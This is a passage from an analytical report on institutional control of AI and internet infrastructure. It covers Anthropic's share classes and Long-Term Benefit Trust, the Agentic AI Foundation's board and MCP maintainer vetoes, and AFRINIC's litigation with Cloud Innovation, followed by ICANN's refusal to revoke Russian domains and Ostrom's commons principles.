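| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |

The general vote covers matters put to all shareholders, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the company's warning that Class A holders will generally be unable to affect any outcome "regardless of how they vote". Issuing more shares does not dilute Class F, because its voting weight adjusts to stay at 50.1%.

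Each co-founder has one vote inside Founder LLC. Any four of the seven therefore control the Class F share, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*, though Libnanews' *Anthropic* notes that some decisions need more. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share's votes are generally divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Seven people cannot tie on a yes-or-no question, so this fallback matters mostly when somebody abstains or has left. The founders still have some influence then, because the Class A votes include about 240 million shares held by each of them.

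Class F ends if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row. The company takes the share back without payment 450 days later. Class A holders would then decide general matters, but they would find it harder to replace the board quickly. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes arrangements, reported by Reuters, under which the directors would split into three groups serving three-year terms, an old defence against hostile takeovers.

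Anthropic issued non-voting Class N shares to other technology companies in return for very large sums. A Class N share earns the same as a Class A share and turns into one if the holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, adds that Amazon's stake is capped at 12%. Anthropic also put Class N shares amounting to about 5% of the company into its own Public Benefit Fund.

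The trust has five seats. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trustees as "financially disinterested", so they should have nothing to gain from a higher share price. Four were in office when Anthropic filed its S-1: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Trustees serve for one year and elect their successors.

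### The trust's majority on the board

Anthropic had promised for years that the trust would eventually choose most of its directors. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, dates the start of that majority to 14 April 2026, when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The trust soon lost its majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous analyst loops (2026), records that Jay Kreps, another director the trust had chosen, resigned in May, and that the trust had still not replaced him in early October.

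That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties, provided he was a director and had no conflict of interest. So Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and the investors' director could together have prevailed over the trust's three directors. The trust kept its right to a majority throughout those months, but did not have one because a seat was vacant.

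The listing also changed who chooses the other three directors. Previously, common shareholders elected two, and holders of preferred shares, a class sold to private investors, elected the third. The trust still chooses four directors, but the founders' Class F shares now carry the majority in all three of the other elections, including the one for the seat that investors used to fill.

### Who can override the trustees

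Published accounts disagree on this point, partly because two documents govern the trust. Anthropic's certificate of incorporation (its charter) creates the Class T share, and a separate trust agreement governs the trustees.

The charter protected the trust strongly before the listing. loops found that Class T could become ordinary stock only if the trust and a supermajority (a set proportion well above half) of several share classes agreed. Nothing in the charter let other shareholders override the trustees. According to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a reading published in 2024, an earlier version also required a set level of shareholder support plus 75% of the board to change the clauses on the trust. On a board of seven, 75% means six directors, so at least three of the trust's four directors would have had to vote for the change.

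The trust agreement is the weaker point. The lawyers who designed the trust wrote in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that a supermajority of stockholders could amend it, as a "failsafe" against the trustees, and that the required supermajority would grow as the technology became more powerful. Anthropic confirmed that such a vote did not need the trustees' consent, but it did not publish the agreement at the time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024) argued that outsiders therefore could not tell whether the trust had any power that large investors could not take away. The criticism was fair, because a threshold of 90% would make the trust hard to remove, while one of 60% might let a few big shareholders remove it.

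The new share classes changed whose votes count. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees join them. This fits what is known of Class E, which Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described in advance as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. On this reading, the founders cannot remove the trust's powers alone, and outside investors cannot remove them without the founders. The failsafe, which its designers presented in 2023 as a protection for stockholders, has become mainly a power of insiders.

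The employees probably would not act as an independent check. They work for managers led by the founders, and many own shares that could lose value if a release were delayed. In the only large test of how a laboratory's staff behave in such a dispute, OpenAI's employees sided with the chief executive against the board.

### If the trustees opposed a release

Suppose Anthropic has finished a new model that the founders want to sell but the trustees believe is too dangerous. The trustees would probably know about the danger before the release, because they see reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards first. But they cannot veto the release or dismiss Amodei. A spokesperson confirmed in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* in 2023 that they would be unable to dismiss him even once the trust had chosen most of the board.

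The trustees would have to act through their four directors. The board selects and oversees the chief executive, so these four, a majority of the seven, could delay the model and replace Amodei if he refused to comply. But directors owe their duties to the company, whose three interests they must balance, and need not do what the trustees ask. If they declined, the trustees could remove them and elect others who agreed with the trustees about the danger.

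The founders' 50.1% would not help them at this stage, because shareholders do not vote on model releases and Class F elects only the other three directors. If every seat is full and the trustees stay united, the trust wins under the formal rules.

The founders would have three ways to respond. They could release the model before the trust had found new directors, since a release takes an evening and recruiting a director for a trillion-dollar company takes weeks. A new board could still withdraw the model, because Anthropic's models run on servers it controls, but it could not undo any harm done in the meantime. The founders could also ask employees to help them override the trust. Or they could threaten to resign and take the research staff with them, as Altman's supporters did in 2023.

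The threat to resign is the hardest to guard against, because no charter can oblige researchers to stay. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she could see a version of the OpenAI crisis happening at Anthropic. Israel's assurance in 2023 is easier to accept if it is read as a statement about procedure. Anthropic's trustees would have to act through the directors, which gives everybody more time to compromise, but a determined board could still dismiss a popular chief executive and lose the staff.

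The trustees might also never start such a fight. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety, and Kingston has similar doubts about the trustees' expertise. None of the four trustees in office at the time of the filing is primarily an AI safety researcher. They could commission advice, but trustees who rely on the company's own reports will find it hard to contradict the people who wrote them.

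The same dispute would be shorter under OpenAI's rules, because the Foundation's safety committee can halt a release directly, without replacing anybody. The committee has the better legal tool, but its members would face the same pressure from staff and investors afterwards.

### Who can sue over a broken mission

Either attorney general can sue the OpenAI Foundation's directors for misusing its assets or ignoring its purpose, without owning a share or proving a personal loss. Suing is harder for private parties. Musk reached trial because he claimed a special interest as a donor, which an ordinary ChatGPT user could not do.

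Anthropic's trust exists to serve a purpose and has no named beneficiaries who could sue the trustees for neglecting them. Its designers wrote that the company can enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough of the company's equity for long enough. If the trustees stopped doing their job, the right to object would belong to the company they supervise and the investors they are supposed to restrain.

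Shareholders can also sue over the balancing duty of a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires them to hold at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. Anthropic's listing therefore greatly lowered the threshold. The Tech Portal values the company at about $1.1 trillion, based on shares outstanding at the offer price of $83, so a 2% stake would have been worth roughly $22 billion. A group of shareholders now needs about 24,000 shares at that price.

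Many more people can therefore bring a claim, though few are likely to win one. Delaware courts generally accept a balancing decision if the directors were informed, had no personal interest in it and made a choice that a sensible person could make. Shareholders who think the company cares too much about safety have the same right to sue. The law gives no claim to members of the public who merely stand to benefit from the mission. Someone injured by a model can sue either company for damages, as with any other product, but damages would not make the board follow the company's purpose.

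### Founders in place of investors

Critics of Anthropic's structure say that it has replaced one unaccountable group with another. Protos complained that public shareholders must take the founders' fitness on faith. A Reuters report, carried by The Straits Times as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, noted that many visionary chief executives have ignored their investors and come to regret it. The structure also exempts Anthropic from the exchange's requirement for an independent nominating and governance committee, because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company". Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee.

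Anthropic replies that the seven are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and Class F lets them do so without losing control. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over training and release, and said the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. No single founder controls the vote at Anthropic, whereas Reuters found that SpaceX's recent share sale concentrated power in Musk.

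The reply is more convincing about the danger from investors than about the danger from founders. If outside shareholders wanted to sell a risky model and the founders did not, Class F would probably prevent the sale. If the founders wanted to sell it, Class F would be no obstacle, and the trust would be the only internal body able to stop them. Requiring four of seven gives limited protection here, because the calculation for trustees in the first section depends on their independence. The seven founders all worked at OpenAI, left it together and now run the same company, and two of them are siblings. They also share a financial interest in Anthropic's success. At the offer price, each founder's Class A shares were worth about $20 billion, so even after giving away 80%, each would keep about $4 billion in Anthropic shares.

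Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter that seem to favour founder control. Since 1980, technology companies that listed with more than one class of stock have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed them by 2.4 points. But these figures measure returns to shareholders, and a founder who puts growth ahead of the mission could produce the same result.

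Investors can also influence a company without votes. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power, with almost $70 billion due within a year. It held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, enough to cover the first year, but paying the rest depends on revenue it has yet to earn. Google, whose Class N shares carry no general vote, can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, Rijo reports. A founder who delays a model to make it safer may therefore have to explain the lost revenue to Google.

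### The two companies and the five questions

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change the rules? | Management day to day. The trust can replace four of seven directors, and four founders control the general vote. | Management day to day. The Foundation can replace every director, and its safety committee can halt a release. |
| Whom can a state order? | The company | The company and, over its charitable purpose, the Foundation |
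| Whom can a regulator, court or victim penalise? | The company. Shareholders can sue over the mission. | The company. The attorneys general can sue the Foundation's directors over the mission. |
| Does the penalty stop the conduct? | Yes, if a court orders a halt, because the company runs its models itself. A fine may not be enough. | The same for models on its own servers, but OpenAI cannot recall the open-weight models it has released. |
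| Can users leave or fork? | They can leave but have no copy of the models to fork. | They can leave, and can fork only the open-weight models. Staff can leave too, as Anthropic's founders did. |

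## The Agentic AI Foundation: AI protocols held by an industry-funded nonprofit

Anthropic and OpenAI keep control of their best models, but in December 2025 both gave the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) software that helps AI systems work with other programs. The Linux Foundation set up AAIF that month as an internal "directed fund," a pool of member companies' money with its own board. The Linux Foundation is a nonprofit that looks after software many companies share, including the Linux operating system.

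### Why competitors wanted a neutral owner

Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to tools and data. A hotel chain that wants AI assistants to make bookings writes a small program, called a server, that lists what its booking system can do and how to ask for it. Any assistant that follows the standard can then use the system. Connecting ten assistants to a thousand tools could take 10,000 separate connectors without a standard, but takes 1,010 with one, because each assistant and each tool needs only a single connector.

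Anthropic published MCP in November 2024. A year later, developers were downloading its toolkits more than 97 million times a month, according to the project's own blog, Model Context Protocol (2025). The Agentic AI Foundation (2025) announced two other founding contributions. Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, contributed goose, a framework for running AI agents. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for files that tell coding agents how to work on a project.

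A company that builds on a competitor's standard risks the competitor changing it to suit its own products or holding back a feature that others need. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) makes this argument about Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard that Google launched so that agents from different companies could hand each other work. More than 150 organisations back A2A, some of them direct competitors, and the post argues that they will cooperate only if none of them controls the standard.

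Anthropic also benefits from donating MCP. It can no longer keep the protocol for itself, but Claude can also use each MCP server that a customer of OpenAI or Google builds. The Linux Foundation told The Stack that the companies "want to make a market here".

MCP was already popular before it had a neutral owner, though. ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot all supported it while Anthropic still owned it, and GitHub credits its growth to its having been open from the start. The transfer probably did more to reassure companies that were about to depend on MCP heavily. David Nalley of Amazon Web Services, who chairs AAIF's board, also credits the transfer with making closer cooperation possible. His example in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) is MCP Apps, an extension that OpenAI and Anthropic developed together and released in January.

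### Who owns the name and the code

The Linux Foundation says it holds the trademarks, but contributors hold the copyright. According to the governance document of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), they keep the copyright in what they write and normally release it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone copy, alter and sell it. The Linux Foundation therefore couldn't sell exclusive rights to MCP or withdraw the versions already in use. The project is legally one "series" of a company called LF Projects, LLC, so there is an entity that can receive court papers.

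### Nine seats on the board

AAIF's board decides how to spend the foundation's money, which members to recruit and which new projects to accept. Board seats depend on the membership fees listed on the Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* page. Each Platinum member pays $350,000 and has a guaranteed seat. The tier is full, with eight members: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Gold members pay $200,000 each and elect one representative to a shared seat, which Shopify's Zhong Wu took in January 2026. Silver members pay between $5,000 and $95,000, depending mainly on their size, and have no seat. Charities, universities and governments can join free as Associates but have no vote.

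By late February, the foundation had 36 Gold members, including Huawei and JPMorgan Chase, whose memberships it announced that month (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). At list prices for companies already in the Linux Foundation, the Gold members would together pay $7.2 million, compared with $2.8 million from the Platinum members. The Gold members shared one board vote, while the Platinum members had eight.

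If each of the nine seats has one vote and a simple majority decides, no single company can pass or block anything, but five together can control the budget. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI could form that majority. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns shares in OpenAI.

New projects go first to a Technical Committee, where each Platinum member has one representative. The Agentic AI Foundation's intake rules require votes from more than half of all committee members, so five must agree and any four can block a project by withholding support. The board, which the Platinum companies also dominate, then gives final approval.

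Other Linux Foundation funds spread technical votes more widely. LF AI & Data's *Technical Advisory Council (TAC)* gives votes to project representatives as well as top-paying members. The Post-Quantum Cryptography Alliance's *TAC Charter* bars any company from appointing or nominating more than two members of the technical council.

### Two people with a veto

Projects in AAIF keep "full autonomy" over technical matters, so paying for a seat on its board does not buy a say over the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, the document that defines how the protocol works. A small group called the Core Maintainers votes on proposed changes. Two Lead Maintainers can veto any of the group's decisions and can appoint or remove its members, and under MCP's contributor rules either can use these powers alone. Lead Maintainers hold their role for life, and if one leaves, the other chooses the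 successor.

Both Lead Maintainers work for Anthropic. David Soria Parra already held the role when MCP moved to the foundation, and Model Context Protocol (2026) announced in April that Den Delimarsky would join him. The core group has eight people, including these two. At least two of the others, Paul Carleton and Peter Alexander, are also at Anthropic, according to Nalley and Model Context Protocol's *January MCP Core Maintainer Update*. Clare Liguori works for Amazon Web Services and Nick Cooper for OpenAI.

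| Decision | Votes needed | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| AAIF's budget | Five of nine board members, assuming a simple majority | Five board members |
| Accepting a new project | Five of eight on the Technical Committee, then the board | Four members of the committee, or the board |
| Changing the MCP specification | The Core Maintainers' approval | Either Lead Maintainer |
| Changing MCP's own governance | A Lead Maintainer's proposal, two thirds of the Core Maintainers, and LF Projects | Either Lead Maintainer, a third or so of the core group, or LF Projects |

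So one company's employees are enough to control the specification. Their four votes out of eight are not a majority, but the Lead Maintainers could appoint more people who agree with them.

The rules try to separate these people from their employer. Maintainers hold their roles as individuals and must put the project's interests before any company's, and no company has a reserved place. If Soria Parra moved to OpenAI, he would keep his veto. The Lead Maintainers are also supposed to explain their reasoning publicly and to step in only when the others are deadlocked or a governance decision is contested. These norms are useful, but a person whose salary comes from Anthropic may find it hard to veto something Anthropic strongly wants.

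When Anthropic gave MCP away, it said the governance model would "remain unchanged", and it largely did. Ownership of the name moved, but who makes the technical decisions changed little. Four days before the handover, Soria Parra (2025) had drafted formal rules for replacing a Lead Maintainer and amending the governance model in *Governance Succession and Amendment Procedures*.

### A server that skips a security check

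MCP lets assistants and servers connect even if they have never dealt with each other. In older login systems, a developer usually has to register an application with a service first. Nalley notes that without this step, attackers can trick users into granting access they shouldn't. An assistant gets into a customer's account with an access token, a kind of digital pass. As one defence, which Delimarsky helped bring into the specification, a token can name the server it is meant for, and a server should refuse tokens meant for other servers.

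Suppose a small accounting company publishes a server that reads its customers' invoices but never makes this check. An attacker with a token for another service might use it to read the invoices.

The foundation has three ways to respond, all of them mild. It could run conformance tests, which check whether a product follows the specification, and publish the failures. In February Nalley listed such tests among the maintainers' proposed solutions. The Linux Foundation could stop the company from using the MCP name or logo in a way that implies approval, though trademark law generally lets a company say truthfully what its product connects to. The project could also exclude the company's staff from its working groups, or AAIF could end the company's membership if it is a member. Members of OpenSearch, another Linux Foundation fund, must sign an agreement to follow its board's policies. A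 similar agreement at AAIF could make passing the tests a condition of membership. None of these sanctions is publicly known to have been used against an insecure MCP server.

The accounting company, rather than any of them, has to repair the server, and a court or privacy regulator can order it to, just as with an insecure website. The company is responsible even though nobody owns the protocol. OpenAI or Anthropic could act faster by refusing to let ChatGPT or Claude connect to the server. They could do this without the foundation because they control those products.

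Finding the server may be harder than penalising its operator. Snowflake's *The Enterprise Guide to MCP Gateways* (2026) describes developers connecting assistants to company databases through servers their security teams don't know about, often with passwords saved in plain files. Snowflake, a data company, has a commercial interest in the problem, but MoonPay's experience suggests it is real. The payments company put more than 200 MCP servers under central control, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *AI Governance in Regulated Industry*. Hu and Rong's second condition, detectability, is the one most likely to fail here. If the server's author was also anonymous and hundreds of companies were running copies, a regulator would have to approach the companies one at a time.

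If a flaw were in the specification itself, the maintainers could correct the text. A regulator could write to LF Projects or to the maintainers' employers, but writing to AAIF's board wouldn't help, because the board has no authority over the text. Even a perfect correction would protect only the users of servers whose operators installed it.

### The foundation's first year

Operators seem to follow the maintainers' lead. On 28 July 2026 the maintainers released a specification that removed sessions, which let a server remember an assistant from one request to the next. Many servers depended on sessions, and the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* describes the release as a break with the earlier standard. The release also introduced a formal policy for retiring old features. The foundation reports that cloud platforms and tool vendors had aligned with the new specification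 within days. Adoption was voluntary, but a company that stayed behind risked losing compatibility with everyone else, which is a stronger incentive than any sanction the foundation has.

AAIF grew from fewer than 40 members to more than 250 by August, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026), but taking part was still not easy for smaller members. Pineda (2026) admits in *A Stronger Voice*, a post on the foundation's site, that the route from wanting to contribute to doing so had "stayed foggy".

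In September the foundation opened an entry level for young projects, some of which get most of their code from the company that started them. To move up, a project needs contributions from at least two organisations over six months. Surtani (2026) argues in *Catch Them Early* that neutral governance is easy to set up early and hard to add later. However, the contribution requirement covers only who writes the code, so a project could meet it while one company's employees kept every veto.

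No company's influence appears to have caused an open dispute in 2026. The closest thing to one was an exchange the day after the launch, on a mailing list of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards. Melvin Carvalho wrote that the fees looked like "a pay for access model". Cornejo (2025) replied that W3C and the Eclipse Foundation also charge fees, and that the money mostly pays for staff. That is true of many standards bodies, but it doesn't address Carvalho's point about what the fee buys.

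### Paid seats and the right to fork

AAIF could be called captured because eight companies, all American, bought guaranteed seats on its board and fill its Technical Committee. They also chair working groups on subjects such as security and regulation. The public bodies most likely to want stricter rules can observe but not vote. Capture in the strict sense requires a single company to control the board, and none does. But a group could still run the foundation for its common benefit, and the five large AI and cloud companies have enough votes to do so. Because all eight companies are subject to US law, the US government could also put pressure on every Platinum member at once.

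AAIF's defenders can reply that the board controls little worth capturing. The board cannot rewrite MCP, and if the maintainers rewrote it for Anthropic's benefit, anyone could fork the protocol. A fork would need a new name but could keep all the existing code.

The threat to fork MCP is credible only from some companies, because a protocol is useful only if both ends of a connection support it. If Microsoft, Google and OpenAI moved their assistants to a fork, server developers would have to follow, and Anthropic knows this. A university that forked MCP to add stronger privacy rules would probably have a better specification that no assistant supported. Surtani tells companies that taking part now is "cheaper" than forking later. The pull towards a single standard is strong enough that IBM merged its agent protocol into A2A within months of A2A's launch.

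The right to fork therefore protects the large companies from one another, which is mostly what they wanted from a neutral foundation. It does little for the public when those companies agree. If they all preferred a lax security rule because a strict one would cost them money, none would have a reason to fork.

### AAIF and the five questions

1. Who can change the rules? For MCP, eight maintainers, subject to a veto by either of two Anthropic employees. For the foundation's money, probably any five of nine board members.
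2. Whom can a state order? LF Projects, the Linux Foundation, the member companies and anyone who runs a server. The US can reach most of the decision-makers.
3. Whom can a regulator, court or victim penalise? The operator of the server that caused the harm, if they can identify it.
4. Does the penalty stop the conduct? Usually, for that one server. Other copies carry on until their operators fix them or the makers of assistants block them.
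5. Can users leave or fork? Anyone can, legally and at once. Only a group that includes several large makers of assistants is likely to take the rest of the industry with it.

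## AFRINIC: a member-run internet registry halted by litigation

The Agentic AI Foundation is only a year old, and its sanctions have yet to face a serious test. No company or state owns the nonprofits that issue internet addresses, and they have enforced rules against their own members for decades, so people who design AI bodies often cite internet governance as a precedent. A registry of AI agents, for example, would do a similar job by giving each agent a unique identifier and recording who is responsible for it.

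Each network on the internet needs numerical addresses that no other network uses. Five regional registries issue them and keep the public record of who holds which. ICANN, a Californian nonprofit, coordinates the system and recognises the registries. The African Network Information Centre (AFRINIC), a nonprofit company in Mauritius, serves Africa and the Indian Ocean. It has 2,625 members, who elect its board, according to Otieno (2026), in *Who manages the infrastructure powering Africa’s digital future?*

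### How a registry punishes a member

AFRINIC has power over its members through a contract, but it cannot switch off anyone's network. *Africa Is Not a Digital Quarry* (CircleID, 2026) summarises the contract's terms. Addresses "are not property", and a member may use them only for the need it described when it applied. A member that breaks this rule must correct the breach or return the addresses. *Cloud Innovation Ltd vs AFRINIC (SCR 5C/30/21) Court Update* (Baya, 2022) quotes a bylaw that also requires members to return their addresses when their membership ends.

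The registry withdraws addresses by deleting the member's entry from its database, and it can then issue them to someone else. Other operators consult the database when they decide whose traffic to carry, so the former holder gradually loses its connections. The sanction therefore depends on thousands of independent operators trusting the registry's records.

### The attempt to reclaim 6.2 million addresses

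Cloud Innovation, a Seychelles company controlled by the businessman Lu Heng, received about 6.2 million IPv4 addresses from AFRINIC in four blocks between 2013 and 2016. IPv4 is the older type of internet address, and its addresses are scarce. They sold for more than $20 each in 2021, so the four blocks were worth well over $100 million.

AFRINIC audited its records in 2020 and concluded that Cloud Innovation was not using the addresses for their stated purpose. Curran, who ran ARIN, the North American registry, supported that finding in *AFRINIC And The Stability Of The Internet Number Registry System* (2021). ARIN had examined where the traffic went. A South African provider announced some whole blocks, which made them appear to be in use in Africa. But providers in Hong Kong and the United States announced smaller parts of the same blocks, and routers follow the more specific announcement.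 ARIN found that the overwhelming majority of the addresses were in use outside Africa, mostly by customers who leased them.

AFRINIC warned Cloud Innovation in June 2020 and began formal proceedings under the contract in March 2021. Cloud Innovation sued, and a judge temporarily barred AFRINIC from ending the company's membership. Another ruling lifted that order on 7 July, and AFRINIC's board voted the next day to expel the company. Cloud Innovation won a new order on 13 July. Its *Litigations and Supreme Court Orders concerning AFRINIC* (2021) complains that AFRINIC did not restore the company's membership until two days later, after a warning about contempt of court.

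On 23 July a judge froze up to $50 million in AFRINIC's bank accounts as security for Cloud Innovation's claim for damages. The freeze lasted 12 weeks. The five registries had a joint emergency fund, but its pledges came to little more than $2 million. AFRINIC's *Court Cases* also lists a claim for $1.8 billion and an attempt to seize all 6.9 million of the registry's unused IPv4 addresses. The court rejected the attempted seizure within days.

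In February 2022 the Supreme Court of Mauritius dismissed one of Cloud Innovation's appeals as an abuse of process. The judges counted eight applications for effectively the same remedy and wrote that the company seemed "bent on having multiple bites at the cherry". But one of the eight had succeeded in December 2021, when another judge, without hearing AFRINIC, again barred it from ending the company's membership. That order remained in place. Because a single order was enough to block the sanction, AFRINIC had to defeat every application before it could act.

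### Cloud Innovation's case

Cloud Innovation denies that it broke the contract. In *Clarifications & Clear Support to the INRS, to AfriNIC*, Wollner (2021) replied to Curran that members may keep their reasons for needing addresses confidential. He added that the company had made 80% of that year's updates to AFRINIC's public database, which he took as a sign of diligence. The company also said that its customers served hundreds of millions of people, who would suffer if AFRINIC withdrew the addresses.

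Lu's broader complaint is that the registries have a monopoly over something valuable, yet their contracts limit what they must pay if they wrongly take it away. CircleID's critique of Lu accepts that AFRINIC, ARIN and the European registry all have such clauses. Lu is right that this leaves a member with little protection against a mistaken withdrawal, which could destroy its business. That is a good argument for an independent appeal and higher compensation, but it doesn't show that a member may ignore the need it stated when it applied.

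### Receivership for a company without a board

By 2023 AFRINIC could not legally make decisions. Its bylaws required at least five directors for a board meeting, and it had four. Its chief executive had left office in November 2022.

In March 2023 Cloud Innovation asked the court to appoint a receiver, a person who takes charge of an organisation and preserves its assets while a dispute continues. The Supreme Court of Mauritius' *African Network Information Centre (AfriNIC) Ltd v Cloud Innovation Ltd & Anor* (2024) recounts the hearing that September. The judge excluded AFRINIC's lawyers because no valid board had authorised them. She then refused, for the same reason, to let one of AFRINIC's managers speak for the staff. She put the state's Official Receiver in charge and gave him six months to organise a board election.

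A former director appealed in AFRINIC's name, which suspended the receivership for more than a year. In October 2024 the appeal judges held that his term had expired and that one director could not have acted for the company anyway. They restored the receivership and allowed two months for the election.

Because AFRINIC was a company under Mauritian law, a court could appoint somebody to act for it when its board was one director short. No court can restore pieces of a key that trustees have lost. The Number Resource Organization, the registries' joint body, welcomed the restored receivership (NRO, 2024), although it had no sympathy for Cloud Innovation.

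The remedy had serious drawbacks, though. The receiver answered to the court, and the members had no say in choosing him. The company whose lawsuits had done much to paralyse AFRINIC also asked for him. Two years passed between the first order and the election of a board.

### The annulled election of 2025

A second receiver, Gowtamsingh Dabee, was in charge of AFRINIC when its members voted in June 2025. A member could carry proxies for only five others, but Dabee also accepted powers of attorney without any limit (ICANN, 2025). On 23 June people arrived with more than 800 powers of attorney, according to the South African providers' association ISPA (2025). AFRINIC then had fewer than 2,400 members, so these documents could have decided the election. One member's representative tried to vote and learned that somebody had already voted with a power of attorney the member had never granted.

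Election officials suspended the vote that afternoon, and Dabee annulled it two days later. He cited an unfinished police investigation and did not say who had obtained the documents. ICANN wrote that "certain entities" might be trying to capture AFRINIC for their own gain. It noted that the Number Resource Society, which had endorsed candidates, had direct ties to Lu.

ICANN could do little about it. Five days before the vote, it had asked the court to order Dabee to replace the committee that oversaw nominations. AFRINIC (2025) reported that the court ruled ICANN had no right to apply. Afterwards, ICANN threatened to review whether AFRINIC still met the conditions for recognition as a registry. That threat is hard to carry out because withdrawing recognition would hurt the members ICANN wants to protect.

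In July Cloud Innovation petitioned the court to dissolve AFRINIC, arguing that only a supervised handover could protect the networks that depend on the registry. Dabee reran the election in September, entirely online and without proxies or powers of attorney, and members filled all eight elected seats. Although the litigation had stopped AFRINIC from governing itself, the registry's daily work continued, and NRO (2025) praised the staff for keeping the service running over the previous three years.

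### AFRINIC at the end of 2026

AFRINIC now has both a board and a receiver, Dabee. An application to discharge him, filed in October 2025, was still pending in April 2026. He was still acting as receiver in November 2026, when Nkosi (2026) described the latest dispute in *Cloud Innovation and AFRINIC dispute membership entry on Mauritius register*.

AFRINIC has two kinds of members. Organisations that hold addresses are "resource members" and can vote for directors. Members in the company-law sense are listed on Mauritius's company register and have stronger rights over who governs AFRINIC. In April 2025, Cloud Innovation became the only address holder to appear on that register. Internet Governance Project's *Has the Supreme Court of Mauritius Resolved AFRINIC’s Governance Turmoil?* (2025) observed that this in effect gave the company a part in AFRINIC's governing board. The entry disappeared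 that June, but a new one, dated 9 October 2026, has replaced it.

Cloud Innovation relies on a court order of 11 June 2025 that directed the registrar to add it to the Mauritius register. AFRINIC relies on an oral ruling eight days later that described the company as only a resource member. The dispute was still open on 6 December, according to *Cloud Innovation says Mauritius register lists it as AFRINIC member* (Williams, 2026). If the entry stands, one member will have powers that more than 2,600 others lack, and AFRINIC will be much closer to capture.

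The petition to dissolve AFRINIC is also still pending. CircleID's *The February Case That Could End Africa’s Internet Registry* reports, citing an unnamed judge, that the petition should return to court in February 2027. Cloud Innovation is still a resource member more than five years after the board voted to expel it.

### ICANN and the Russian domains

AFRINIC had a sanction in its rules but could not carry it out. In 2022, ICANN refused to impose a sanction that was within its technical reach, saying it lacked the authority. A few days after Russia invaded, Ukraine had asked it to revoke Russia's internet domains, including .ru. ICANN coordinates the root zone, the master list that tells computers where to find each top-level domain, so removing an entry is technically simple. Its chief executive, Göran Marby, replied that ICANN had no power to impose sanctions and that its job was to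 keep the internet working.

The refusal followed from how the US had given up its own control. The Commerce Department had overseen the root zone through a contract with ICANN and had to authorise each change. In 2014 it announced that it would hand over this role, but only to an arrangement that no government or group of governments led. The contract expired on 1 October 2016. Companies, engineers, civil society groups and governments now share the power to enforce ICANN's bylaws and remove its board.

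No state was in charge, so Ukraine had no government it could persuade to order the change. The same arrangement protects Ukraine's own domain from a hostile majority of states. A body that could disconnect an aggressor could also disconnect a dissident region, and ICANN would have no agreed way to tell the two apart. Governments could still act through intermediaries. In the same week, the EU banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik and required internet providers in its member states to stop carrying them.

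ICANN remains a Californian corporation, so it is still subject to American law. In *Weinstein v. Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016), victims of attacks linked to Iran asked American courts to let them seize Iran's .ir domain. The appeals court refused because of the harm to others who relied on the domain system, but it did not hold that ICANN was immune from such orders.

### Ostrom's principles and AFRINIC

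The best evidence that groups can enforce rules without an owner comes from pastures, fisheries, forests and irrigation canals. Each user of a shared pasture gains by adding another cow, but if everyone does so the grass disappears. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom described communities that had prevented such overuse without a private owner or the state, some of them for centuries. Many economists had concluded that only one or the other could do this. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let families send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. A local official fined those who sent more and kept half the fine, which gave him a reason to count carefully.

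Ostrom identified eight principles that the lasting arrangements shared and the failed ones often lacked.

| Principle | Did AFRINIC have it? |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource, and on the resource itself | Partly. The parties dispute who counts as a company-law member. |
| Rules that suit local conditions, with costs in proportion to benefits | Partly. Need-based rules suited African networks, but leasing addresses elsewhere paid well. |
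| Users can help change the rules | Yes on paper, but there was no working board from 2022 to 2025. |
| Users, or people answerable to them, monitor the resource and its use | Partly. The audit came four years after the last block. |
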